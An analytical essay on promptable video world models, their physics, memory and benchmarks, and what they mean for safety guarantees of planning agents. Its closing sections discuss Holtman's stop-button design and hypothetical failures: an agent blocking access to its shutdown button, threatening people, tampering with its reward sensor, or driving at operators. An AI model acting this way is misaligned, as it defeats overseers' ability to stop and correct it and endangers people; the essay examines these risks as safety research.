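An output filter checks generated frames and blocks or discards those with unwanted content, whether that content came from the text, the starting image or the network's own tendencies. If an object appears in 1% of sessions and the filter misses 10% of those, it gets through in 0.1% of sessions, or 1,000 in every million. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to intervene during generation, in which a vision-language model examines half-finished images and writes a negative prompt for any unsafe content it finds.

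The filter should check whether the road has vehicles, rather than whether it is free of them, because vision-language judges agree less with humans on negated questions. Elfatairy and colleagues found this with all eight judges they tested, comparing questions such as "is the bench wooden?" with "is the bench non-wooden?"

An output filter could come closest to enforcing "nothing else exists" if it used a list of permitted objects and rejected any session in which it detected something other than the door, the box, the robot and the parts of an ordinary room. It would catch even objects the author never thought of, but only if they came into view and the detector recognised them. In a live session, the filter would also have to check each frame before the user or agent saw it, which at Genie 3's 24 frames per second would leave about 42 milliseconds per frame.

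### Testing for absence

Since none of these methods guarantees absence, developers have to test for it. Suppose an unwanted object appears in a fraction p of sessions. The chance that n independent sessions all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean sessions, the bound is 3/300, or about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing 300 clean sessions would have been less than 5%.

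A rate of 1% would be tolerable in a game, but it allows up to 10,000 occurrences in a million training episodes. To reduce the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean one-minute sessions, or 50,000 hours of video.

The calculation also assumes the checker never misses the object. If the checker detects only 80% of occurrences, the bound after 300 clean sessions rises from 1% to 1.25%. The sessions must also be independent. The 1,440 frames in a minute of video are linked, so they don't count as 1,440 tests.

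Even a correct bound applies only to the kind of sessions the testers ran, because the probability of a rollout depends on the actions as well as the prompt. Suppose an unwanted person appears behind the door half the time somebody opens it, but testers open it in only one session in a thousand. The person then appears in 0.05% of sessions, and a test of 300 sessions has about an 86% chance of never showing the person. An agent that opens the door in every episode would meet the person in about half of them.

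Training is likely to cause this kind of change, because it is meant to change what the agent does. Testers can sample sessions from the agent itself, but the new bound holds only while the agent keeps acting the same way. In the PDDL room, by contrast, the model checker covers every sequence of actions the file allows, including those no agent has tried.

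## Whether a prompt can set the rules of the world

The PDDL room has odd rules. For example, the robot can't walk anywhere without the box. A planner follows these rules exactly because the file contains no others. The author of a physics simulation can set equally arbitrary rules. The physics engine MuJoCo represents gravity as three numbers, one for each direction. If the author moves the vertical value, −9.81, to a horizontal direction, everything falls sideways.

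A user can prompt a world model for sideways gravity, but the model learned its dynamics from videos in which things fall down. Simulating real physics accurately is a separate ability from replacing it with other rules when prompted. A model could simulate falling objects perfectly and still never produce sideways gravity on request, while a model with poor physics could sometimes show balls drifting sideways regardless of the prompt. Benchmarks often merge the two abilities into one physics score, although a robot developer mainly needs the first and the designer of a fantasy game may need the second.

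### Near-identical frames with opposite outcomes

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a model predicts the correct outcome rather than just a plausible one, using pairs of nearly identical starting frames with opposite outcomes. In one pair, the centre of mass of a 20 cm cube is 2.9 cm inside the edge of a desk in one frame, so the cube stays put, and 2.9 cm past the edge in the other, so it falls. The model generates a video from each frame separately, with a prompt that names both possible outcomes. It solves the pair only if both videos show the correct outcome. Random guessing would solve 25% of pairs, and always giving the same answer would solve none.

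The benchmark, FlipTest, has 300 pairs of frames, half from MuJoCo simulations and half showing everyday scenes, such as a ring thrown at a post. Of the 11 video models tested, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 did best. It got 31.3% of the everyday pairs and 5.3% of the simulated pairs right, an average of 18.3%. No model did better on the simulated pairs. The models usually generated the same outcome for both frames in a pair, so one of the two videos had to be wrong.

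The 25% guessing baseline is a little harsh on the models. Two automated judges had to agree on each outcome, and an unclear video counted as a failure, whereas a guess is never unclear. Unclear videos matter for CogVideoX1.5, which produced at least one in 62 of the 150 simulated pairs, but they don't explain the result for Gemini Omni Flash, which showed the same outcome in both videos in 100 of the pairs.

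The pictures contain enough information to get the answer right. In a second test, Luo and colleagues moved the object in three equal steps, and only the middle step crossed the tipping point. The video models changed their outcome about as often on the harmless steps as on the decisive one. A vision-language model that answered in words from the same frames changed its answer on 61% of the decisive steps and 15% of the harmless ones. A coding agent that wrote programs to measure the picture solved 93.3% of the everyday pairs. Another agent also rebuilt the scenes in MuJoCo, but running the simulation changed only 4 of its 761 answers, so the hard part was measuring the positions precisely rather than predicting the outcome from them.

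Asking for real physics in the prompt didn't help. The prompt for the simulated box task includes an instruction to continue the video "with real rigid-body physics" and a note that the outcome depends on how far the box overhangs. No model solved any of the task's 15 pairs.

Gemini Omni Flash did much better when the prompt included the outcome (the box falls or the box stays), solving 73.7% of pairs. Only one judge scored this version, which accounts for a small part of the increase. The stated outcomes were all true. But if a model can hardly tell the two frames apart, it would probably follow swapped prompts almost as often, for example by making a stable box fall. Swapping the prompts would be an easy way to test whether the text can override the picture.

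FlipTest covers mostly rigid objects, with one deciding factor per scene. Only 59 of the 300 everyday frames come from filmed footage, and the rest are edited photographs or synthetic stills. The models also received no user input while generating each video, so the results apply less directly to interactive worlds.

### Interactive models compared with Unity

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WMEVAL*, tested six interactive models against Unity, a widely used game engine. The models were Project Genie, LingBot-World, Matrix-Game 2.0 and 3.0, HY-WorldPlay and Waypoint-1.5. They built nine scenes in Unity, ran the same sequence of controls in the engine and in each model, and compared the generated video with the positions, speeds and events that Unity recorded. Because the models have different controls, they ran only the tests that each model's interface could support. Unity employees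 took part in the study.

The clearest result comes from a chain reaction in which a ball rolls, hits a domino and sets off a cascade. An automated judge accepted the whole chain in 3 of 15 runs from Project Genie and 13 of 15 from Unity itself, so the judge makes some mistakes, but far too few to explain the gap. Single stages usually looked right. When the judge answered questions about one stage at a time, such as why the ball starts to move, it got 90% right for Project Genie's videos and 100% for Unity's. WorldExam found a similar weakness in other models, whose characters often moved as instructed without affecting the objects they hit.

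Physical quantities were also inaccurate. In a billiards scene, the error in the ball's momentum and kinetic energy averaged 26.8% of the peak value for Project Genie and 23.3% for Matrix-Game 2.0, compared with 4.9% for the same measurement on Unity's own video. In a driving scene, Project Genie turned the car as commanded but overshot the endpoint by 9.39 metres. Matrix-Game 2.0 moved the camera forward while the car stayed parked.

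A model's output can differ from Unity's and still be realistic, because the network has to fill in details that a starting frame doesn't show, such as how heavy a ball is or how quickly a car responds to a key. This weakens the driving result in particular. The chain reaction is better evidence, though a heavy domino might reasonably stay standing. Shadows are better still, because one sun can't shine from several directions. Hu and colleagues inferred the sun's direction from the shadows of different objects, and in every model the directions disagreed by about 60° or more.

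The study also scored how well each generated scene matched its text description. In the first-person chess scene, Project Genie scored 0.91 out of 1, LingBot-World 0.94, and Waypoint-1.5 0.93. Waypoint-1.5 doesn't accept text, so its score must come entirely from the starting picture, which probably accounts for most of the other models' scores too. The study cites Google's 2025 model for Project Genie, so these scores don't test the claim that Genie 4 has better physics.

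### Prompts that ask for a violation

*Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether prompts can override real physics. It compares 53 prompts written to contradict physics, called Anti-AV-Physics, with 268 prompts for ordinary events. In one Anti-AV-Physics prompt, a cat opens its mouth and barks like a dog, with the sound matching its lips. In another, thunder comes before the lightning. One of the ordinary prompts places a ringing alarm clock in a foam-lined box, where it becomes quieter.

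Three annotators watched each eight-second clip and answered yes-or-no questions about the physics of the picture, the physics of the sound and the match between them. A clip passed only if the majority answered yes to every question. For the violation prompts, the questions were about the requested outcome, so the thunder had to come first. A high score on these prompts means the model broke the rule as instructed.

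| Model | Ordinary prompts passed | Violation prompts passed | Number of violations (of 53) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.660 | 0.208 | 11 | 68.5% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 0.343 | 0.189 | 10 | 44.9% |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.216 | 0.113 | 6 | 47.7% |

Cui and colleagues think the models fail for different reasons. In their view, Seedance 2.0 has learned physics fairly well but can't follow an instruction that contradicts it, while Kling 3.0 Omni and Veo 3.1 have learned less physics and also don't follow the instruction.

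Some of Seedance's failed clips support this. One prompt asked for a ball that makes a splashing sound on a dry gym floor. The model added the splash but also covered the floor with a thin layer of water, so the sound made physical sense. Another prompt asked for a voice that becomes clearer when the speaker closes a helmet visor, but the voice became muffled, as it would in reality.

The size of the drop is weaker evidence. Seedance fell furthest mainly because it started highest, and it still produced the most violations. With only 53 prompts, even its lead over Veo could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap (roughly 12–34% for Seedance and 5–23% for Veo). The two sets of prompts also describe different scenes, so harder scenes may explain some of the drop. A direct test would take each ordinary prompt and reverse only its outcome.

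The ordinary prompts state the correct outcome as well as the event. As a check, the researchers deleted the outcome from 195 of them, so that the alarm clock goes into the box but the text doesn't mention the volume. Seedance's pass rate fell from 0.626 to 0.595, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of its correct physics therefore came from training, and describing the outcome added little. Cats in generated videos almost never bark unless someone requests it, so the text probably did cause most of the 11 violations, and so contributed more to the low score than to the high one.

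### Stating a cause instead of a result

The violation prompts all describe a result, but a rule normally describes a cause, such as how slippery a surface is, and the simulator computes the result. *One Model, Two Physical Stories* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a video model can produce the right result when the prompt gives only the cause. The model was NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, which can answer questions in text as well as generate video.

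In one scene, a cube rests on a ramp tilted at 25°. It should slide if the friction coefficient μ is below a threshold:

μ < tan 25° ≈ 0.466

The prompt described the scene and gave the value of μ but not the outcome. The researchers tried three values below the threshold and three above it, with eight random seeds each. The cube stayed still in all 48 clips, which was correct only for the 24 with high friction.

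In another scene, a cube starts moving across a flat table and friction stops it after a distance

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the starting speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling the speed should make the cube travel four times as far. In the videos where it slid, it typically travelled about ten cube-widths whatever speed the prompt gave. When the researchers asked the same model about these scenes in text, it answered all 22 questions correctly. The right answer was available in one part of the system and had little effect on the video.

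Descriptions of the result had more influence, although not always. Adding that the cube slides down the ramp didn't move it in any of eight clips, but describing where it should be at particular times made it move in six. False descriptions also had an effect. A one-metre pendulum swung in six or seven of eight clips with a neutral or accurate prompt, but in only three of eight when the prompt described it as hanging still. Prompts mostly failed to set exact amounts. When the prompt specified a swing of four times the bob's diameter, the median was seven.

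The study covers one family of models and few seeds, so the exact rates are uncertain. A smaller version of Cosmos3 also failed to follow the stated numbers, so the problem is less likely to be a fault in one checkpoint.

Sideways gravity is a harder request than any of these because it is a general law. A single sentence would have to change how balls drop, water pours and lamps hang, even in rooms the user hasn't entered yet. Neither the violation prompts nor the friction values test this. A tester could add "gravity pulls to the left" to the prompt, drop several different things in each generated world, and count the worlds in which they all go left. The tester could then repeat this in the same number of worlds generated without the sentence, to see how often it happens anyway.

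### World models trained to read rules

Some world models learn to take their rules from text because their developers train them to. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) presents one called LED-WM, built for a simple game. The player moves around a 10 × 10 grid with three other figures, and must collect a message from one and deliver it to another, the goal, without touching the third, an enemy. A short manual describes each figure's role and movement in one sentence, such as "The ferry chasing you is an enemy". In the next game, the ferry might be the goal and stand still.

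LED-WM has to work out which sentence belongs to which figure. For figure i, the network computes a query qᵢ, a list of numbers based on the figure's symbol and on whether it has been moving towards the player or away. It computes a key kⱼ and a content vector vⱼ for each sentence j, then combines the sentences:

γᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), eᵢ = Σⱼ γᵢⱼvⱼ

Here d is the length of the query. The softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, so the sentence that best fits a figure counts most. A ferry that keeps approaching the player should match the sentence about the chasing ferry. The network places the result, eᵢ, in the figure's grid square and learns from millions of steps of play to predict what happens next. A separate program, the policy, learns to play inside these predictions.

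The researchers then tested the policy on games it had never seen, with new manuals. The table compares its win rates with those of two earlier methods, CRL and EMMA, which learn to play from the manual without building a world model. The EMMA figures are for a version that practised on easier games first.

| Test games | LED-WM | CRL | EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short games | 100% | 88% | 88% |
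| New combinations of movements, after training on only one | 51.6% | 76% | 95% |
| Games with five other figures | 35.0% | 32% | 22% |

The middle row matters most. In every training game, one figure chased the player, one fled and one stood still. LED-WM won 96.6% of the test games that kept this combination, but only about half of those whose manual described a different one, such as three chasers. The model was trained on games with chasing and could interpret the word, but the combination never changed in training, so it never needed the manual to identify it.

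A related set of games includes more varied movements in training. LED-WM averaged 1.31 points, out of an apparent maximum of 1.5, on test games that only put familiar figures in new groups, and 1.16 on games with new combinations of movements and new roles. An earlier language-based world model, which needed demonstrations by an expert player, reached at most 1.18 on the new groups and 0.62 on the new movements and roles, each with a different training method. These scores aren't directly comparable with win rates, but new movements seem to lower performance much less after varied training.

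So text can set the dynamics if the training data vary them and the text describes the variation. The evidence is limited to symbols on a small grid, and every test game used movements from LED-WM's training, so nobody tested a manual describing a new one, such as moving in circles. Win rates also measure the world model's predictions only indirectly, because they depend on the policy too. When Nguyen and Lee used the world model to rehearse new games before playing them, the average score in the familiar-movement games rose only from 1.448 to 1.451.

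A network trained on ordinary video gains much less from learning to use such text. Gravity points down in almost every clip, so stating its direction in a caption would add no information. Friction varies, but captions don't give friction coefficients. A developer who wanted promptable gravity could render scenes in a physics engine with gravity pointing in many directions and state the direction in each caption. The grid games suggest this would work for directions similar to those in training, though video is a much harder setting.

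### Which rules a prompt controls

A prompt has the most control over single events where either outcome would look ordinary, such as whether a box near an edge falls. Requests for events that contradict physics succeed much less often, about one time in five for Seedance. Specifying numbers such as speed and friction had almost no reliable effect in Cosmos3. Whether a prompt can set general laws is untested, and the simulated world's laws probably come from the training video.

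A prompt may still be able to produce unusual physics that people have often filmed or animated. "Inside a space station" could plausibly make objects float because the training data includes footage of astronauts, and a cartoon style might bring cartoon physics. In those cases the prompt selects a set of rules already in the training data. It would probably also add other things found in the same footage, such as a spacesuit the user didn't want.

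A user can't look up the inherited rules, because no file lists them. Asking a language model doesn't work either, since even Cosmos3's own text answers didn't describe its videos. The user can only find the rules by experiment, such as rolling the same ball across the same floor in a few hundred sessions and recording how far it goes, or moving a box past the edge of a table in small steps to find where it starts to fall.

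Such experiments may not find a stable rule. In Cosmos3's flat-table scene, seven of the eight random seeds each gave the same type of outcome at every stated speed, so the random starting noise mattered more than the physics in the prompt. A measured friction value would then be an average over seeds, and any single session could behave quite differently.

The results may not carry over to another scene either. In two of WMEval's scenes, motion in Project Genie matched the commanded direction almost perfectly, but in a third, where the user was also just rolling a ball, it tended to go the wrong way. A robot developer would therefore have to repeat the measurements in the scene where the robot will train, using the movements it will make.

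## Whether one prompt yields one stable world

The layout of a generated building can vary between sessions, just as the friction of its floor can. Suppose two people type "A room with one door, one box and one robot" and get rooms that look much the same, with the door shut. In one session the robot opens the door onto a corridor, and in the other onto a broom cupboard. Both results are consistent with the prompt, which doesn't specify what is behind the door.

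A formal model would specify what is behind the door before it opens. If someone adds a corridor and a cat to the PDDL room, the initial state makes "the cat is in the corridor" true or false, and it stays that way until an action changes it, whether or not the robot looks. A frame-by-frame generator can leave this undetermined until the door opens. Its history contains pictures of a shut door, and the network samples a corridor or a cupboard when it generates the open door.

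### Seed and path

Creating a place only when somebody reaches it can still give a stable world. The game Minecraft generates its terrain as the player approaches, but it computes each piece from the world's seed number and the piece's coordinates. The player finds the same hill from any direction, so one can treat the hill as having been there all along. In a video world model, what appears behind the door depends on more:

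- Minecraft: content = f(seed, location)
- Video world model: content = g(prompt, seed, everything shown and done so far)

Even with the same prompt and seed, what is behind the door could depend on what the robot does before opening it. If the robot opens the door at once, the network generates the view from a few seconds of history. Pushing the box around for half a minute first changes both that history and the random noise used to generate the new frames. A prompt and a seed therefore fix an outcome for each sequence of actions, but different sequences may produce different buildings.

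Sessions started from the same prompt might agree most of the time about what is behind a door. If the room looks like an office, the door may open onto a corridor after nearly every route through the room. A tester could check this by saving a session just before the door opens, continuing it a few hundred times with different noise, and repeating the test after various detours around the room.

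Even basic properties can depend on irrelevant details. *WorldRoamBench* describes first-person scenes in which Genie 3 let the camera pass through walls more often when no held object was in view than when the same scene showed a cup or a weapon. Describing the subject as human in the prompt didn't fully remove the difference. The benchmark gives no rates for this, but it suggests that whether a wall is solid may not depend on the generated room alone.

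The program has a definite state at every moment, made up of the stored frames, the current prompt and the random number generator. That state contains no entry for the cat, so a verifier can't look up whether the corridor is empty.

### How a model keeps what it has shown

Once a door has opened, the corridor behind it is part of the history that the model can use to keep later frames consistent. Oasis, a generated imitation of Minecraft, was an early example of this failing. Willison (2024) noted that when the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, Oasis could lose the player's location and produce a new world.

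The simplest kind of memory is a limited window of past frames. The open model LingBot-World, for example, can run long sessions with a window of 21 stored frames plus one early frame that it never drops. An object that stays in view can outlast the window because each new frame copies it from the last, with small errors. Once something has been out of view for longer than the window, it is no longer in the network's input. If the robot then returns to the door, the network has to generate a new corridor.

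Other models store old views and retrieve the relevant ones. NVIDIA's Lyra 2.0 estimates the geometry of each frame and uses it to find past frames that show the place the camera is facing. This can reproduce a corridor seen much earlier if the system picks the right frames.

A third approach builds an explicit three-dimensional scene, which a tester can inspect directly. Gen3C keeps a 3D cache of what the camera has seen, renders the cache from each new camera position, and uses the rendering to guide the video network. The network still generates the final frames, so they can deviate from the cache, and the cache holds nothing about places the camera hasn't seen.

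Genie 3 has no explicit 3D scene, and according to Google its visual memory covers one minute at most. Sessions can now last three minutes, so by the end the model can no longer use what it showed in the first two. If a robot opens a door in a corridor early in the session and returns near the end, the corridor may look different.

TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* reports that the drift Google DeepMind acknowledges in Genie 4 includes objects that abruptly change or vanish. A longer memory wouldn't necessarily fix this, because an object can also change while it is in view.

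### Orbia

*Orbia* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark led from the National University of Singapore, tests whether generated videos form a consistent 3D world. It covers 19 world models and eight ordinary video generators. Each model receives a starting image, a scene description and a camera path that leaves the starting view and returns to it. The benchmark has 480 short cases of about 22 seconds and 240 longer versions of one minute.

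Orbia's most relevant score measures whether generated content persists. The camera visits a region that the starting image doesn't show, moves away and returns, and software compares the two views for appearance, depth and surface position. The model can generate anything on the first visit, because that view becomes the standard for the second. A model could therefore score perfectly while producing a corridor in one session and a cupboard in the next from the same prompt. The score measures stability within a session, which is necessary but not sufficient to guarantee that one prompt yields one stable world.

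All scores run from 0 to 100, but they combine several rescaled measurements, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half the scene survived.

| Model | Main way of keeping earlier content | Preserves the starting image | Preserves generated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWM-H3 | Window of recent frames | 69.26 | 70.28 |
| Lyra 2.0 | Retrieval of past frames through geometry | 68.79 | 70.25 |
| Gen3C | 3D cache | 75.23 | 68.58 |
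| Genie 3 | Not published | 61.01 | 54.41 |
| LingBot-World | Window of recent frames | 59.56 | 50.71 |
| Voyager | 3D geometry | 58.65 | 43.72 |

The type of memory doesn't determine the result. The seven world models that use scene geometry average 60.9 for generated content and the ten that don't average 56.1, but the best and worst scores show how much the groups overlap. Voyager may have done badly partly because the set-up started each new segment of its video from the last frame of the previous one.

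Time away from a place matters more. On paths that go forward and back, the world models' average for generated content fell from 66.21 in the short videos to 40.96 in the minute-long ones. The median gap between visits was 8.5 seconds in the short videos and 29.5 seconds in the long ones. The lowest long-video average, 37.32, came from paths that go past an object into a hidden area, return, and then visit the area again, which is much like opening the same door twice.

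Checking the starting view is a poor substitute for this test. Models that preserve the starting image well also tend to preserve generated content, with a rank correlation of 0.87 in short videos. But across the cases of a single model, the correlation averages only 0.35. The corridor can change during a session even if the box and the door still look exactly the same.

A revisited place can also look similar but differ in detail. The video generator MiniMax-H3 scored 77.27 on a measure of general visual content across different views, but only 17.32 on a measure of visual detail at the same view. In such cases, a corridor may have different doors when it is revisited. That could be good enough for a film, but not for a robot that has to find a particular door.

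Lu and colleagues ran Genie 3 through the Project Genie webpage. They uploaded the image and description, had a script press keys on a schedule, and downloaded the video. Genie 3 accepts key presses rather than exact camera positions, so the camera may not have returned to quite the same spot. Such a mismatch could lower its score for generated content, half of which comes from comparing frames directly. Its score of 54.41 may therefore understate its memory.

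### WorldRoamBench

*WorldRoamBench*, first published in June 2026, tests stability over 10 to 60 seconds in 1,006 cases. It covers ten open models and two closed ones, Genie 3 and Alibaba's Happy Oyster. For the memory test, key presses send the camera along a path and back. Software finds the point where the camera actually turned around, builds one 3D point cloud from the outward trip and another from the return, and compares them.

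One part of the score, retention (R), falls when the return trip lacks structure from the outward trip. The other, anti-hallucination (A), falls when the return trip shows structure that wasn't there before. For first-person sessions the memory score is

2RA / (R + A)

which is high only if both parts are high. If R = 0.9 and A = 0.3, for example, the score is 0.45. A model can't do well by bringing back the old corridor and adding a staircase to it.

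| Model | Memory, up to 15 s | Memory, 15–30 s | Memory, 30–60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 80.10 | 72.21 | 61.84 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 73.72 | 69.52 | 53.91 |
| SANA-WM | 70.83 | 46.48 | 61.03 |
| Happy Oyster | 67.06 | 62.72 | 41.32 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 72.96 | 59.75 | 29.91 |
| Average of all 12 models | 65.41 | 54.47 | 41.28 |

Over the same range, the average score for following key presses fell only from 82.58 to 79.63, so a user can keep control of the camera while places outside its view change. Individual figures are noisy because only 103 first-person memory cases are spread over the three session lengths. SANA-WM's recovery in the longest sessions is probably noise.

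Genie 3 had the highest overall score in first-person view (70.32), and Happy Oyster had the highest in third-person view (70.66). Alibaba researchers led the project, so Happy Oyster's result needs some caution, although Genie 3 is a competitor's model.

Genie 3's memory score declined even though every view in the test was at most a minute old, so the one-minute figure is better read as an upper limit than as a period of reliable recall.

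Genie 3 has the best memory in *WorldRoamBench* but ranks eleventh of 19 world models for generated content in Orbia. Several of the models that beat it in Orbia weren't tested in *WorldRoamBench*, but Lyra 2.0 was in both, and it ranks above Genie 3 only in Orbia. Differences in scoring probably explain some of the discrepancy. *WorldRoamBench* detects the actual turning point and compares whole trips, including the area in the starting image, so it penalises imprecise steering less. Orbia focuses on newly generated places at scheduled times.

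*WorldRoamBench* also had to operate both closed models through their websites with browser automation. Its researchers trimmed the downloaded videos to start when movement began and checked them by hand. They couldn't access Genie 3's sampling settings, so they couldn't have fixed the seed and replayed a session.

### Prompts typed during a session

A tester may walk the length of the corridor and see nobody in the video. If the user then types "a man steps out of the corridor", the next frames can still show a man.

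A PDDL file lists every action and its effects, so a proof can cover them all. A typed prompt is like an additional action that can have any effect the network can generate. Any earlier claim about what will happen in the world therefore holds only if nobody types a prompt that changes the outcome.

A prompt can also change things it doesn't mention. A request for rain might alter the light, the window or the box. Google DeepMind warns of drift in Genie 4 sessions with several complex edits.

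A developer can block typed prompts during a test, but in Genie 4, Gemini also steers the scene between the user's inputs. The developer would have to switch that steering off too, or include Gemini's behaviour in the claim.

### What a guarantee would have to cover

To guarantee a requirement r for the worlds generated from a prompt c, someone would have to show that

for every seed, action sequence, session length and series of later prompts: r holds in the resulting rollout

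In the PDDL room, a verifier can cover every action sequence because different sequences lead back to the same four states. A video world model has no such small set of states, because different routes through the room leave different frames in memory, and each set of frames can lead to a different continuation. With the nine inputs in *WorldRoamBench* and one choice per second, a one-minute session has 9⁶⁰ possible action sequences, or about 2 × 10⁵⁷, before counting seeds or prompts.

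Developers can narrow the claim that one prompt yields one stable world. They can end every session after 30 seconds, disable text input, limit the agent to a few actions or use only seeds from an approved list. Each restriction makes testing easier but the simulator less useful. If they fix the session length, text input, actions and seed, they are left with a single video, which a person can check by watching but which gives an agent no choice of actions.

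### Training on many worlds

Training an agent may not require a single stable world. DeepMind, quoted by The Decoder, says that world models make it possible to train agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments. On this view, variation between runs of the same prompt is useful, such as a door that opens onto a corridor in one run and a cupboard in another. An agent that trains in thousands of buildings has to learn to check what is behind each door, because it can't rely on memorising one layout.

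This is a good reply when the goal is high average performance and the generated worlds vary in the same ways as the places where the agent will work. Developers can then measure the agent's success rate on newly generated worlds and confirm it in real buildings. They also need to make sure rare but dangerous situations appear often enough for the agent to learn from them, for example by prompting for a person behind the door.

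Sampling more worlds doesn't correct an error they all share, such as floors with too much grip. TechRadar points out that an agent trained on inaccurate physics may become good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation.

Each world must also stay stable for as long as the task lasts. An agent learning to avoid obstacles in front of it may need only a few seconds of stability. But another task might require a robot to leave a tool in the corridor, work in the room for 40 seconds and then fetch the tool. If the tool has often vanished or moved by the time the robot returns, the robot will learn that remembering where it left things is useless. Generating more worlds with the same fault would only reinforce that lesson.

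## What this does to safety guarantees for planning agents

A chess engine can beat any human player, yet nobody worries that it will try to win by bribing the arbiter. One explanation is that its model doesn't include the arbiter. The model consists of positions, legal moves and results, and every plan the engine considers is a sequence of moves. The confinement argument extends this explanation to other planning agents:

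1. The agent evaluates plans only in the model its designers supply.
2. The model contains only what its specification states.
3. The specification does not mention X, which could be the agent's operators or the computer it runs on.
4. Therefore the agent never chooses a plan for its effect on X.

With a hand-written model, the conclusion follows directly. Let M(plan) be the outcome the model predicts and let U be the score for an outcome. The planner picks the plan with the highest

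U(M(plan))

If nothing in M represents X, two plans that differ only in their effect on X have the same predicted outcome and the same score, so the planner can't rank one above the other.

The conclusion covers only the reasons for choosing a plan, not the plan's effects. A chess engine that searches for hours can still overheat its computer. A robot whose model has no people in it won't choose a route in order to hurt someone, but it also won't steer around people.

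The designers also have to check what the model's variables track, because the names in a planning file don't determine this. For example, a file might never mention an "operator" but include an "obstacle 3" that stands in an aisle until something makes it move. If obstacle 3 is the operator, the planner can choose a plan because it drives the operator away.

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* argues instead that a chess bot can't consider actions outside the game because its training never rewarded them. That may be right for a network that picks moves directly, but it is a claim about what training tends to produce. A program that searches a fixed list of legal moves can't return anything else, regardless of how the network that scores the positions was trained.

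### Holtman's planning worlds

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes the clearest use of the argument. The paper is about hypothetical AI systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving. Holtman separates the "learning world", where the agent acts, from the "planning world", the model it uses to decide what to do. Designers deliberately make the planning world wrong in ways that improve safety.

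His main example is an emergency stop button. In the learning world, the agent stops acting once someone presses the button, but in the planning world, a press has no effect. The agent has no direct incentive to stop people from pressing the button, because a press doesn't lower the value of any plan it compares.

A planning world can include both the shutdown button and the people, and omit only the link between a press and the agent's stopping. The model often needs to include people, because a verifier in the guaranteed safe AI framework can't show that a plan harms nobody if the model contains no people. Designers may therefore want a model that includes people but leaves out certain advantages of interfering with them, which requires precise control over the model's rules.

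Holtman describes several ways the protection can fail. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips might find that it can make more by threatening people, and that threats work better if it first blocks access to the button. This indirect incentive can arise without the missing link, as long as the agent has a realistic model of how people respond to threats. Errors in its learned predictions could also lead the agent to damage the button by accident. Holtman concludes that no technique can provably reduce such risks to zero and recommends several redundant safety mechanisms.

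He also warned that if an agent learns its planning model from sensor readings, the model may come to include the agent's own computer. An agent whose reward depends on a paperclip-counting sensor could then compare plans to make more paperclips, tamper with the sensor, or change the count inside the computer.

### When a prompt replaces the specification

Suppose a designer gives a planner a promptable world model and the prompt "A warehouse with shelves, boxes and one robot." The prompt doesn't mention operators, but the generated warehouse may contain a worker in a high-visibility vest or a control panel on the wall, because real warehouses often do. If it does, the model contains more than its specification states, so premise 2 is false.

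One could defend the premise by counting the whole trained network as part of the specification, but then nobody could confirm premise 3, that the specification doesn't mention operators. The training videos are full of people, and no one can determine what the network learned from them. Adding "no people" to the prompt doesn't solve this, since naming something to exclude it often makes it more likely to appear.

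Without the guarantee, the planner will target its operators only if they appear in the rollouts it compares, its actions affect them there, and the effect improves the score. Genie 3's narrow range of actions and weak simulation of other agents currently make the second condition hard to meet. But these technical limits don't come from the prompt, and a better model would remove them.

A generated picture of a server room does not give the planner knowledge of any particular server. The simulated rack has no network address and no connection to the machine that runs the agent, so if the simulated robot unplugs it, the simulation continues. The planner gets no reason to unplug the real machine and no information about where it is.

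The reply is strong for hardware but weaker for people, because general knowledge about people also applies to particular people. A world model may have learned that pedestrians step aside when a vehicle drives towards them, a reaction that WorldExam rewards. The operators would probably step aside too, so a planner could choose to drive at them to clear the aisle.

It is also weaker when the prompt is a photograph of the real workplace. The first frame then shows a particular rack in its actual position, and the network's predictions about that rack may be true. Robot developers have good reason to use such photographs, since a plan for a generic warehouse is of little use in a real one.

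Holtman's stop button would be especially hard to reproduce with a prompt. The designer needs a world in which somebody presses the red button and the robot keeps moving. A network trained on ordinary video has probably learned that pressing a stop button stops the machine, so it may restore the link the designer wanted to remove. Writing "the button does nothing" in the prompt would probably not work, because video models usually fail to follow unusual rules.

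### SIMA in generated worlds

Premise 1, that the agent evaluates plans only in the supplied model, fails for the best-known agents in Genie worlds. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) presents an agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the smaller Gemini models. The agent receives video frames and an instruction and produces text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. The team trained it on recorded gameplay, then by reinforcement learning in games and research environments.

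The team then placed this agent in photorealistic city and nature scenes from Genie 3, which it had not seen in training. The agent found its way to requested places in the examples the team presents, but they give no success rate.

In these tests, the agent acts inside Genie rather than consulting it as a model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of a world model: a planner can query it to compare actions, an agent can learn from the experience it generates, or developers can use it to evaluate an agent. The confinement argument applies only to the planner. An agent that has learned from generated experience may never consult the world model again, but it can keep the biases it picked up from that experience.

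SIMA 2 also has a great deal of built-in knowledge. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it interpreted this as the red one. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English. In Minecraft, which wasn't among its training games, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. Its predecessor, which had no Gemini model, completed only two types of task.

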